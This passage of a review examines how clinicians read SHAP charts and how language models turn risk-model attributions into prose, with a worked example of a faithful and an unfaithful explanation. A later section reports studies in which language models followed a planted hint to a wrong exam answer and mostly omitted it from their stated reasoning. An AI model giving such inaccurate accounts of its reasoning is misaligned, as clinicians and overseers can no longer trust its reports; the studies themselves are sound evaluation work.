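In its order authorising the ImmunoScore, the FDA (2024) listed incorrect interpretation and over-reliance among the risks to patients. It requires makers of this type of software to show that the intended users can interpret the results correctly, and to display the information they need to do so alongside the output.

In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tested 15 nurses and 15 providers (doctors and others who diagnose and treat patients). Each completed eight assessments based on real, anonymised patients and saw the screen with and without SHAP values. The researchers recorded whether the clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly and whether they felt the values helped them understand how the algorithm had reached its result.

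The clinicians were correct in 235 of 240 assessments, or 98%. They reported better understanding in all 240, and all 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values.

The 98% is good evidence that clinicians can read the display, which is the most basic of the five abilities that "understanding" can mean. The layout probably helps, because a nurse can tell from separate "increasing" and "decreasing" lists which way each parameter pushed the score without knowing what a SHAP value or a baseline is. Neither measure depends on whether the score was right, so a clinician who read every value correctly would count as a success even if the score put the patient in the wrong category.

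The unanimous answers about understanding and preference are weaker evidence, because people who have just seen an explanation added to a bare score have little reason to say that it told them nothing. The 240 answers also came from only 30 people. The first author and at least three co-authors work for Prenosis, according to the affiliations that Watson, Updike and colleagues list. That doesn't make the count wrong, but an outside team should repeat the test, preferably with questions about the baseline and the unit.

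### Illnesses that change by the hour

A plain bar chart with no measurement times can make old and new values look equally current. On the ImmunoScore's sample screen, a clinician orders the test at 22:48. The blood pressure and temperature are a minute old, the respiratory rate at the top of the list is more than four hours old, and the white cell count is from 11:48 that morning. The screen prints the time beside each value, so a careful reader can notice the difference.

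Clinicians in two sets of interviews asked for trends. Ten of the 14 Australian critical-care clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to use data such as changes in vital signs over time, rather than routine figures such as length of stay. One senior nurse pointed out that every clinician already knows that patients who stay longer are at higher risk. In Germany, one of the cardiologists interviewed by Haas and colleagues said that for several blood results the trajectory mattered more than a single value. Another said that "an 83% probability alone tells me little", but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

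The largest comparison of charts designed for this purpose concerned patients who might soon need a breathing tube. Researchers trained a model on ten variables recorded over seven hours from 4,608 critically ill patients and calculated SHAP values for its predictions. They drew three charts that included time: a force plot, a bar chart and a heatmap that used two visual signals at once. The 206 clinicians, recruited online through Prolific, answered comprehension questions that had correct answers and rated each chart.

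The heatmap received the highest ratings for perceived usefulness and fit with clinical work, but these ratings may not match how accurately people read the charts. All three charts included time, so the comparison doesn't show that any of them is better than a snapshot. It does suggest that developers who want to show change over time should try a heatmap before an animated or repeated force plot.

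### What cardiology staff didn't understand

Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about three explanations of the same patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. A model had predicted the risk from seven blood measurements. The explanations were SHAP bars, a table of counterfactuals (small changes to the patient's values that would change the prediction) and an "anchor" (a rule specifying which values are enough to produce the prediction). The interviewers gave a short introduction to each explanation before asking about it.

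Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first, and several praised it as quick to read. Yet seven were unsure at some point what its values meant. One cardiologist with 25 years' experience said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." The axis labels and units confused several others. A brief explanation cleared this up, and only a few asked for more detail.

Six participants made a different mistake with the counterfactual table, taking its three rows, each a separate hypothetical patient, for one patient's results over time. The mistake is understandable because clinicians routinely read rows of results from successive blood tests. It suggests that developers should be wary of any layout that resembles a familiar chart but means something else.

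The participants also suggested adding reference lines for normal or threshold values to the SHAP chart, and one nurse said that the chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. Normal ranges help clinicians judge the patient, but the bars don't show whether a value is normal. A chart that includes both has to explain that an abnormal value can still lower the score, as with the white cell count in the ImmunoScore.

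Ten participants said that the SHAP chart matched their own clinical reasoning. One young cardiologist would have guessed that NT-proBNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, would matter most, and it ranked first in the chart. Such a match makes a chart easier to accept, but it suggests only that the chart is plausible. The interviews also used a single, unsurprising case, and Haas and colleagues recommend that later studies include unusual ones.

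### When two explanations conflict

Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians a prototype that displayed a patient's vital signs for the past 24 hours and a prediction of deterioration. Beside the prediction, it listed the three main factors according to each of two attribution methods, which gave conflicting explanations. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top, while the second left it out of its three factors. For another patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

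The clinicians' comments explain why this bothered them so little. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Twelve treated the explanation as a prompt to examine the patient, and three pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same decision. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong.

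Going to the bedside whichever factors are on the screen is a sensible way to use an alert, but it makes clinicians poor judges of explanations because they have no reason to complain when a chart names the wrong factors. Their tolerance also had limits. Three clinicians warned that ambiguous factors could be confusing, and twelve said that agreement with their own thinking increased their trust. A hospital therefore gains little by showing two lists of factors, and it can't rely on clinicians to tell it which list is better.

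### Preferring a chart and judging a prediction

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP with two alternatives at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine watched a training video, then each judged ten real patients from the COVID-19 pandemic, for whom a model had predicted either admission or care at home. For every patient they saw SHAP bars, a small decision tree that could be read as if-then rules, and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of probabilities linking the features. They rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide.

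SHAP scored highest on both ratings, but preferences varied by specialty. The infectious-disease doctors chose SHAP for 72% of cases, while the emergency doctors chose it for 44% and the tree for 36%. One emergency doctor, thinking aloud during the survey, liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency staff use. Both doctors who thought aloud spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree.

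Being able to read the chart easily did not lead the doctors to question the model. Half of the predictions were wrong, meaning they differed from the hospital's actual decision, and the doctors knew that some were wrong. They still agreed with 86% of the 100 predictions on average, so even if they accepted all 50 correct ones, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

This is weaker evidence against the charts than it looks. The doctors gave a verdict only after seeing all three explanations, and nobody judged the cases without them, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed to their verdicts. The cases the model got wrong also seemed to be harder ones, where a reasonable doctor might have disagreed with the hospital. The study does show that doctors can rate a chart as clear and helpful while agreeing with most of a model's errors.

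### Reading more into a chart than it contains

A person can read every bar correctly and still draw conclusions that the chart doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people recruited online rather than a sample of clinicians. Each participant saw four explanations of one model: its structure, a map of its predictions, a counterfactual and feature importance. The explanations accurately described simple models, so any misunderstanding came from the reader rather than a faulty explanation.

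For each explanation, participants judged two statements, one about something the explanation conveyed and one about something it left unspecified. For example, a chart for one person doesn't show which features matter most to the model in general.

Feature importance and the prediction map were the easiest to understand, but people also drew unsupported conclusions from them most readily. Confidence made this worse, because when an explanation could not settle whether a statement was true, people who misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. When the explanation could settle it, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong.

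Clinicians might do better, since they know more about the subject, or worse, since they have more theories to read into a chart. The interviews in Germany offer slight evidence that they might do worse. Four of the 15 participants thought the SHAP chart could support specific treatment steps, and one cardiologist said the contributions would inform medication doses, but a SHAP value doesn't show what a treatment would do. Another participant saw the danger in the counterfactual table, which showed a lower risk with higher haemoglobin. He said someone might respond by ordering a transfusion, which would be the wrong step.

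Some researchers print a warning in the chart's caption. *Association of the systemic immune-inflammation index with consciousness disturbance*, a 2026 study of blood clots in the brain's veins, includes a waterfall chart with a caption noting that SHAP describes the model's behaviour and does not establish causes. None of the studies of readers described here measured whether such a caption changes what people conclude.

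Xuan and colleagues' method is easy to adapt for clinicians. For the sepsis patient with a 27% risk, a developer could ask whether respiratory rate raised the prediction more than C-reactive protein did, which the chart shows. The developer could then ask whether the risk would fall to 18% if the respiratory rate returned to normal, and offer "the chart doesn't show this" as an answer. A clinician who gets only the first question right can read the bars but may still act on a risk estimate that the model never produced.

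### A checklist for a chart of one prediction

| Check | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Print the baseline, the patient's prediction and the unit on the chart. | Seven of the 15 participants in Haas and colleagues were unsure at some point what the SHAP values meant. |
| Say whether the total is a probability. | The FDA's summary on Innolitics warns that an ImmunoScore of 20 is not a 20% chance of sepsis. |
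| Give each colour one meaning, and say in words which features raised the risk. | Red can mean "raised the risk" in a force plot and "abnormal" in a laboratory report. Clinicians were right in 98% of assessments of a test whose sample screen sorts features into labelled lists. |
| Show normal ranges, with a note that the bars use a different comparison. | Cardiology staff asked for the ranges, and a raised white cell count can still lower the score. |
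| Show when each value was measured and, where possible, its trend. | Ten of the 14 clinicians in Rahman and colleagues wanted trends, and values on the ImmunoScore's sample screen were up to 11 hours old. |
| List the inputs that were missing. | The ImmunoScore's sample screen says that albumin was unavailable. Joyce Acorn's chart would simply have had no bar for an unrecorded symptom. |
| Show how certain the prediction is. | Six of the 14 Australian clinicians asked for the level of certainty or possible bias. |
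| Keep the first view short and put further detail behind a click. | Seven of the 14 wanted simple, optional explanations, and eight of the 15 in Germany wanted to combine formats. |
| Show one attribution method and name it. | Clinicians paid little attention to conflicts between two methods, so a second list is unlikely to help them find errors. |
| Budget for a few minutes of training. | A brief explanation resolved the confusion about SHAP values in Germany, and the doctors in Bergomi and colleagues watched a video first. |
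| Test readers on what the chart leaves out as well as on what it shows. | In Xuan and colleagues, the easiest explanations led to the most unsupported conclusions, and people who drew them were overconfident. |

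## Writing the explanation in words

A written explanation can state the baseline patient and the unit and direction of each contribution, which bar charts often leave readers to guess. It can also contain claims unrelated to the model's calculation. Developers use three procedures to generate the text, and the choice of procedure affects how easily a reviewer can spot such claims.

| Procedure | Where the reasons come from | What a reviewer can check them against |
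|---|---|---|
| Template text | Software inserts feature attributions into fixed sentences. | The attributions. One review of the sentences covers every patient. |
| Rewritten attributions | A language model turns a list of attributions into prose. | The same list, but separately for each patient. |
| Self-written reasons | A language model makes the prediction and gives its own reasons. | The patient's record, for the facts. For the reasons, only further runs of the model on altered inputs. |

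### Template text

Joyce Acorn's written explanation is generated from a template, so its numbers are correct whenever the calculation is correct. A badly worded phrase in the template, such as the ambiguous "increased this risk by 30.793%", appears in every patient's explanation, but the developer only has to correct it once.

Template text, however, reads like a list. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) distinguishes such descriptions from narratives, which are story-like explanations with causes and effects. Language models are good at writing narratives, but attributions support causal claims only about the score, such as that smoking raised it.

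### How a language model rewrites attributions

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes an early MIT system that turns SHAP values into prose. One part, NARRATOR, writes the text and another, GRADER, scores it. Both ran on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

The software first sorts the features by the size of their SHAP values, keeps the largest, and writes each one as a name, a value and a contribution. For the sepsis patient with a 27% risk, the list would begin (respiratory rate, 28, +9), (C-reactive protein, 140, +7). A short note explains this format, and another describes what the model predicts, which gives the unit of the contributions.

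The prompt then asks the language model to turn the list into a readable narrative. The language model doesn't make the prediction or calculate the contributions. According to MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Zytek restricts it to the wording so that it has less opportunity to introduce inaccuracies.

A later experiment supports this division of work. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o to identify on its own the words that mattered most to a program that classifies medical studies. They scored each explanation by masking its top-ranked words and measuring how far the program's prediction moved. SHAP and another standard attribution method both scored about 0.22, while GPT-4o scored below 0.03.

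The developer sets the style by writing three to five example narratives and adding them to the prompt. Without examples, the narratives averaged 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 2.5 for fluency, meaning how well they matched the style that readers wanted. With five handwritten examples, fluency rose to 3.6 but accuracy fell to 3.1. The best overall result, 3.8 for accuracy and 3.7 for fluency, came from combining one handwritten example with three that the software had generated and GRADER had rated fully accurate.

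The content of the examples also needs checking. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) found that EXPLINGO's output strictly follows its examples. One of Zytek and colleagues' examples, about a child's chance of passing a class, includes the claim that male students are more likely to fail, which can't be inferred from one child's SHAP values. Another, about a poisonous mushroom, ends with "Be careful!" A hospital that includes a disease mechanism or advice in its examples should expect similar statements in its explanations.

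GRADER then compares each narrative with the SHAP list. It scores accuracy, completeness and fluency, and a formula scores conciseness from the word count. Early versions regularly missed a reversed direction when the number beside it was right, so the team added an instruction to check directions. GRADER's accuracy scores agreed with human labels for 48 of the 50 narratives in the final test, and it caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones. However, the team had adjusted the prompt against those same 50 narratives until agreement reached at least 95%, so GRADER would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

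Comparative words also caused problems. GRADER scored every narrative in one set about PDF files as inaccurate, probably because the narratives used words such as "larger" and GRADER had no information about typical file sizes. NARRATOR didn't have that information either, so the scores were arguably justified.

A stricter design, used in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), has a language model extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative. Ordinary software then compares them with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction. This avoids a known weakness of language models, which judge general quality much as people do but are worse at verifying numbers, according to evidence cited in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). Extraction can still go wrong, though Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully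 correct.

If a narrative still fails, the software can hide it and show the chart instead, as Zytek and colleagues recommend.

### A faithful and an unfaithful paragraph

Joyce's Occlusion-1 values support this explanation of her score:

> QCancer estimates a 31.9% risk that Joyce Acorn has gastro-oesophageal cancer. Difficulty swallowing made the largest difference. Without it, the estimate would be 1.1%. If she were 40 instead of 65, it would be 3.2%. Without indigestion it would be 9.8%, without smoking 14.2% and without loss of appetite 20.6%. Her body mass index of 30.6 slightly lowered the estimate, which would be 34.1% at an index of 25. Each of these alternative estimates comes from changing one entry and keeping the others the same, so the differences cannot be added together. They explain the calculation, not the cause of her symptoms.

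A language model could just as fluently produce this one:

> Joyce Acorn has a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. The main factor is her difficulty swallowing, without which her risk would be about 24%. Her age of 65 and her indigestion also raise the risk. Heavy smoking has caused the indigestion by damaging the lining of her gullet. Loss of appetite adds to the concern. She should stop smoking to lower her risk and have an urgent endoscopy.

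| Words in the second paragraph | Fault | What QCancer's calculation supports |
|---|---|---|
| "without which her risk would be about 24%" | Wrong number | The estimate would be 1.1%, which is below the 3% referral threshold. |
| "which heavy smoking has caused" | Causal wording | Smoking and indigestion each raised the score. The calculation does not link one to the other. |
| "by damaging the lining of her gullet" | Invented mechanism | The model contains a weight for heavy smoking and no information about tissue. |
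| Nothing about body mass index | Dropped protective feature | It lowered the score by 2.2 points. |
| "should stop smoking to lower her risk and have an urgent endoscopy" | Advice the model never gave | QCancer estimates a probability. It does not estimate the effect of stopping smoking or choose a test. |

Some of these additions may be clinically sound. A score of 31.9% is far above the threshold for referral, but that threshold comes from a guideline, which the text should cite.

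Checking the value, direction and rank of the three largest features would find no error in the second paragraph. It lists difficulty swallowing, age and indigestion in the right order, with the right values, and says that each raised the risk. To catch the five faults, the reviewer or the software has to compare every number with the calculation, make sure the paragraph mentions the main features that lowered the risk, and question any statement that has no matching entry in the underlying list.

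*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* recommends recording which SHAP values, thresholds and knowledge-base entries lie behind each generated statement. Such a record would immediately expose the invented mechanism. The review also expresses the hope that generated summaries will tell clinicians what adjustments follow from the features, which SHAP values alone cannot do. *From principles to practice* is more careful and recommends that interfaces make clear that attributions describe the model's behaviour, not causal relationships.

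### How often the rewriting goes wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, though not on medical data. It covered 400 people whom models had flagged as credit risks or as likely to leave a job, fail at school or fail a bar exam. Five language models explained each prediction from its three largest SHAP values.

| Language model | Feature values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
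|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

All five models copied values fairly accurately. The two small ones got the direction of the effect wrong for about a quarter of the features, which matters to hospitals that run small models on their own servers to protect patient data. In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad result, which Van den Bulck and colleagues call a plausible falsehood. In the employment data, for example, having one to five years of experience always helped the employee, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases because it associated longer experience with stability.

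Other errors arose when none of the listed features seemed to explain the result. For a third of the students, the three largest features all pointed towards passing, but the software had flagged these students because the alert threshold was only 10%. Two language models then described favourable features as risks, telling students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past". The same could happen in medicine if a model's baseline is above its alert threshold, as it may be when developers train on equal numbers of patients with and without a disease.

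Language models also used information that the risk model hadn't been given. The prompt included each student's health, with a note that the prediction didn't depend on it. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of explanations for students in poorer health, and nearly half of those mentions described it as affecting the result. Leaving health out of the prompt removed almost all of these mentions. A hospital can likewise send the language model only the data that the risk model used.

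### Ninety-nine out of a hundred

In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed human check of a clinical system. Their model predicts whether a patient with a mental health condition will return to the emergency department within 30 days. The prompt for each explanation combined the SHAP values with the patient's data, statistics for all patients and the score ranges that count as low or high risk. The language model could therefore compare a patient's four visits in two months with the average of 1.03, which EXPLINGO's shorter prompt could not have supported.

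A medical student and a graduate student in clinical informatics independently compared 100 randomly chosen explanations with the patients' records, the SHAP rankings and the statistics. Both found that 99 matched their sources. The remaining explanation gave a risk factor as 92 instead of 93, an error with no clinical consequence.

One error in 100 is a good result, although a sample of that size is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The evaluators' categories are harder to interpret. The paper reports 99 out of 100 for each of factual accuracy, clinical consistency, logical coherence and agreement with SHAP, but a wrong digit shouldn't make an explanation illogical, so the evaluators may have given each explanation one verdict instead of four. Clinical consistency also means agreement with medical knowledge, and the sentence about Joyce's damaged gullet would meet that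 criterion.

A written explanation can match its source exactly and still mislead. In 60% of visits, the patient's exercise habits were unclear from the record, and this "unclear" category was among the features that most influenced the model. Ahmed and colleagues warn that it probably reflects gaps in the paperwork. If an explanation accurately reported that unclear exercise habits raised a patient's score, a clinician could easily take that as a fact about the patient.

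The 99 matches don't show that the predictions were right. The model identified only about a third of the patients who returned. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether the explanations changed clinicians' decisions.

Errors can enter before the language model receives the list. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, built a system that explains the risk of poor pain control after abdominal surgery. They call its attributions "SHAP-inspired", but their formula replaces one feature at a time with a randomly permuted value and records the change in the prediction. The result is closer to an Occlusion-1 value with a random baseline. A paragraph that calls these numbers SHAP values would pass every check against the list but mislead readers about how the software calculated them.

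### Do risk scores and SHAP values improve the text?

In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what a risk model's output adds to a language model's reports on patients. They gave GPT-4o the data of 120 intensive-care patients in three forms: clinical values alone, clinical values with a predicted risk of death, and clinical values with both the risk and its SHAP values. For each form of the data, GPT-4o wrote a report on each patient under three prompts of increasing complexity. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the 1,080 reports out of 100.

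| Prompt | Clinical values only | With predicted risk | With predicted risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed, with the task broken into parts | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Adding both the risk and the SHAP values raised the average score under every prompt, by 1.2 to 5.3 points. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. With clinical values alone, the conversation scored 20 points higher than the simple prompt.

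The score measures the quality of a clinical report, including its recommended tests and treatment, rather than how many sentences match the SHAP values. A report could therefore gain points for content that didn't come from the risk model. In one example, GPT-5 mini, the highest scorer in a later comparison, added possible diagnoses and disease mechanisms to each risk factor. Yeh and colleagues count this as greater depth. Clinicians may well find these additions useful, but the report should separate them from the reasons for the risk score.

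Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, combine even more sources in a system that predicts deaths in hospital among patients with acute heart failure. Its language model receives SHAP values, a structured medical vocabulary, curated clinical knowledge and the patient's notes. Its narratives scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, against 0.558 for SHAP output. This agrees with other evidence that readers like text, but it doesn't test faithfulness.

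The risk model did not use the notes, so a sentence drawn from them may be true of the patient without being a reason for the score. But if Joyce's doctor had mentioned her trouble swallowing only in the free-text notes, a language model that read them could usefully point out that the symptom was missing from QCancer's inputs. It would have to distinguish what the notes contain from what the risk model used.

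### When the language model makes the prediction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury*, asked language models to predict whether older patients would develop kidney injury after surgery and to give their reasons. Given ten worked examples, GPT-4o was right for 63.7% of patients at the hospital that supplied the examples, and for 68.7% and 70.3% in two outside datasets. About half the patients in each dataset had the injury, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The best conventional model was equally accurate at the first hospital but only about 58% accurate in the outside datasets.

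A reviewer can check the facts in such an explanation against the patient's record, and its medical claims against a textbook. But there is no list of attributions to show whether those facts produced the answer. The worked examples add to this doubt because they show how to justify an answer that is already known. The researchers made them, under doctors' supervision, by telling a language model each patient's outcome and asking for the reasoning that led to it.

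Language models generate text one word or word fragment at a time, calculating each from the whole input using billions of weights. Training teaches them to produce the kinds of reasons that people write, but it doesn't ensure that those reasons describe the calculation. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written before the answer may influence it, but some other part of the input may already have determined the answer.

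*SHIELD*, a system for sorting orthopaedic referrals, uses a language model in a more limited way. A separate classifier reads a radiology report and assigns a referral category, and the language model then looks for phrases in the report that justify that category. A reviewer can confirm that the phrases are in the report, but the phrases are not evidence of what the classifier used. If the category is wrong, the language model is still instructed to find support for it. The paper says the aim is to match clinicians' reasoning patterns, not to explain how the classifier works internally.

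### Testing whether stated reasons are the real ones

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam and asked the models for their reasoning. They then blanked out one reasoning step at a time and ran the model again. Removing a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

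This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because an answer can rest on several reasons even if removing any one of them would not change it. For example, resetting Joyce's difficulty swallowing takes her score below the 3% referral threshold, but resetting any one of the other five features does not. By this test, those five would count as irrelevant, although QCancer used them all.

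Afolabi and colleagues also report that overall accuracy fell slightly when steps were missing. Removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, but the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly at the start, so there were far more right answers than wrong ones.

Their test with hints is more convincing, because the researchers planted the influence themselves by adding a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. In a patient's notes, an earlier doctor's mistaken guess might have a similar effect, though the study didn't test this. Some irrelevant cues had little influence on the models' choices, such as always placing the right answer at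 position B in the worked examples.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging explanations by the hint test alone. An explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because any short text leaves out most of the calculation. Many explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and in some settings up to 90% mentioned the hint when the models were allowed longer reasoning. Limited space doesn't seem to explain Afolabi and colleagues' results, however, because Claude acknowledged the hints most often even though they capped its answers at 300 tokens (words or word fragments).

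Researchers can also test a model by cutting its reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. Such work is rare in medicine. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field and found no clinical study that compared a model's internal processing with its stated reasoning.

For a risk prediction, the most practical test is to calculate attributions for the language model itself and compare them with its explanation. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) did this with financial data. In some cases, a model's self-report described a feature's effect as positive when the SHAP values were strongly negative. The paper suggests that the self-reports depended more on what the features' names implied than on patterns in the data. Asking for a rationale helped only a little.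 For one model, Gemma 2 9B, average agreement between stated and measured effects rose from 50.0% to 57.2%.

### An endocrinologist reads the reasons

*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests REVEAL, a system that predicts type 2 diabetes from a patient's last two clinical notes. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, makes ten predictions and writes an explanation after each one. A smaller model scores these attempts, and the final prediction is a vote among the highest-scoring ones, so no single explanation accounts for it.

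A senior endocrinologist judged a small set of patients from the notes, then read REVEAL's explanations and judged again. The explanations didn't change the judgement in any case. The endocrinologist and REVEAL agreed in two of the four published cases.

REVEAL rated a 40-year-old woman as high risk, but the endocrinologist thought her risk was rising and would not yet call it high. Her records show no diabetes. REVEAL's explanation listed high blood pressure, a slightly raised glucose level, a slightly raised muscle enzyme, asthma and a cough. These all sounded medically relevant, but most were weak evidence. The explanation also put the glucose result under the heading of high triglycerides, which are a different measurement.

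In the other case, REVEAL rated a man with a body mass index of 55.7 as low risk. The explanation described him as severely obese but gave this less weight because his body mass index had not risen much since the previous measurement. It also cited his normal blood sugar. The endocrinologist rated him as high risk, saying that severe obesity and Hispanic ethnicity should have counted for more. The man did develop diabetes.

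The review involved one specialist and a handful of patients, so it can't show how common such errors are. In a separate test, the researchers gave Llama only a patient's race, ethnicity or sex. Its output was inconsistent about which groups have more diabetes, and it cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for a claim that the agency's figures contradict.

The endocrinologist judged whether REVEAL's reasons were medically sound, which leaves open whether the model actually relied on them. For the man with severe obesity, a developer could check by changing the body mass index in his notes from 55.7 to 25 and running the model again. If the predicted probability of diabetes barely changed, the explanation would be faithful on that point and the prediction itself would be at fault. If the probability fell sharply, the model had relied on his weight, and the explanation was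 wrong about how it reached its prediction.

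## Choosing between chart and text

A developer who has correct attributions and a paragraph that matches them can show clinicians the chart, the paragraph or both. Researchers have usually compared these options by asking readers which they prefer or how well they think they understand, and text often scores higher. Those answers measure only perceived comprehension. In an experiment with 163 people that also asked a question with a right answer, most readers got it wrong.

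### Three explanations of the same cancer risk

Rago and colleagues ran the experiment featuring Joyce Acorn partly because an earlier chart had improved neither general practitioners' trust in QCancer nor their use of it. The chart showed how heavily QCancer had weighted each feature, and the researchers behind it suspected that the doctors had found it hard to understand.

In their new experiment, Rago and colleagues compared a SHAP bar chart, an Occlusion-1 bar chart, and the Occlusion-1 values written out in sentences. They expected both Occlusion-1 versions to do better than SHAP, because each Occlusion-1 value is simply the difference between two predictions.

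The participants were 94 members of the public recruited online, representing patients, and 69 medical students at UK universities, with an average age of 22, representing clinicians. Only 2% of the public participants and 3% of the students had ever used a medical AI tool.

Each participant judged four fictitious patients. Two patients came with the SHAP chart and two with an Occlusion-1 explanation, which half the participants saw as a chart and half as text. For each patient, participants named the most important feature, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it. On a new page, they chose which of four definitions best described a feature's percentage.

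The average ratings for understanding were all between 5.5 and 6.8. The table shows the differences in points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The regression behind these estimates adjusted for differences in average rating between raters and between patients.

| Comparison | What changes | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 text against SHAP chart | Content and format | +0.80 (0.42 to 1.19) | +0.67 (0.18 to 1.16) |
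| Occlusion-1 chart against SHAP chart | Content | +0.04 (−0.37 to 0.45) | +0.51 (−0.07 to 1.09) |
| Occlusion-1 text against Occlusion-1 chart | Format | +1.06 (0.19 to 1.94) | −0.09 (−0.97 to 0.79) |

Both groups felt they understood the text better than the SHAP chart, though the advantage was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations. For the public, the advantage seems to come from the format, because putting the same numbers into words added about a point, while changing the content made almost no difference.

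The students' results don't show the same pattern. They rated the Occlusion-1 chart and text almost equally, so their preference over SHAP may have come from the simpler numbers. But nobody saw Occlusion-1 in both formats, so this comparison is between different people and its interval is wide. Text could be almost a point better than the chart or a point worse.

Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP values in text because they saw no way to describe SHAP in words without either overwhelming readers or misrepresenting it. For the model with two features, a sentence can still be accurate: "Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added, difficulty swallowing added 16 points and age added 12." For Joyce's six features, the average covers 720 orders. Software that turns SHAP values into prose usually leaves out the averaging and writes only that swallowing "added 16 points",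 which is also how an Occlusion-1 value would be described.

Without a written version of SHAP, the experiment separates the effect of content from the effect of format only for Occlusion-1. It can't show whether SHAP would also be easier to follow in words, although several of the systems that write explanations with a language model use SHAP this way.

The results for trust were less consistent. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, by 0.46 points. The only reliable difference among the students was that they trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart, by 0.57 points. When the text and chart had the same content, neither group reliably trusted the text more.

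These regression results are a safer guide to trust than the paper's averages, one of which is probably a copying error. The paper gives the students' average trust in SHAP charts as 6.73, the highest of the three, but the same paragraph describes trust in SHAP charts as the lowest. That average and its standard deviation are identical to those for the students' understanding of the text.

### Few readers knew what the percentage meant

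Most people could read the explanations at a basic level. Among the public, 72% named the most important feature correctly for at least three of their four patients, and 86% of the students did. The question about the percentage was much harder. Participants chose among these descriptions:

- the change in predicted risk when the feature goes from its current value to the baseline value (correct for Occlusion-1)
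- a representative importance of the feature's value relative to the baseline, based on different combinations of the other features' values (correct for SHAP)
- the feature's share of the predicted risk
- the risk that the tool predicts, on average, for people who have the same value of that feature.

Rago and colleagues report the results as odds, which are converted to percentages here (odds of 0.64 become 39%). A typical member of the public had about a 32% chance of choosing the right description for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1. A typical student had a 24% chance for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1. Guessing would give 25%, and only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than that. A direct comparison found no reliable difference between SHAP and Occlusion-1 in either group.

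Participants had just read the answer, because a note above every Occlusion-1 explanation stated that a percentage shows how the predicted risk would change if the feature had its baseline value and the others stayed the same. Developers therefore can't assume readers will understand a number just because its definition is printed beside it.

The question was somewhat unfair to people who saw SHAP charts. SHAP divides nearly all of Joyce's 31.9% risk among her features, so for her chart it is almost true that a feature's percentage is its share of the risk, but the scoring counted that answer as wrong. Rago and colleagues accept that the task may have been too difficult, but argue that poor results with such simple descriptions cast doubt on how well people understand feature attributions in general.

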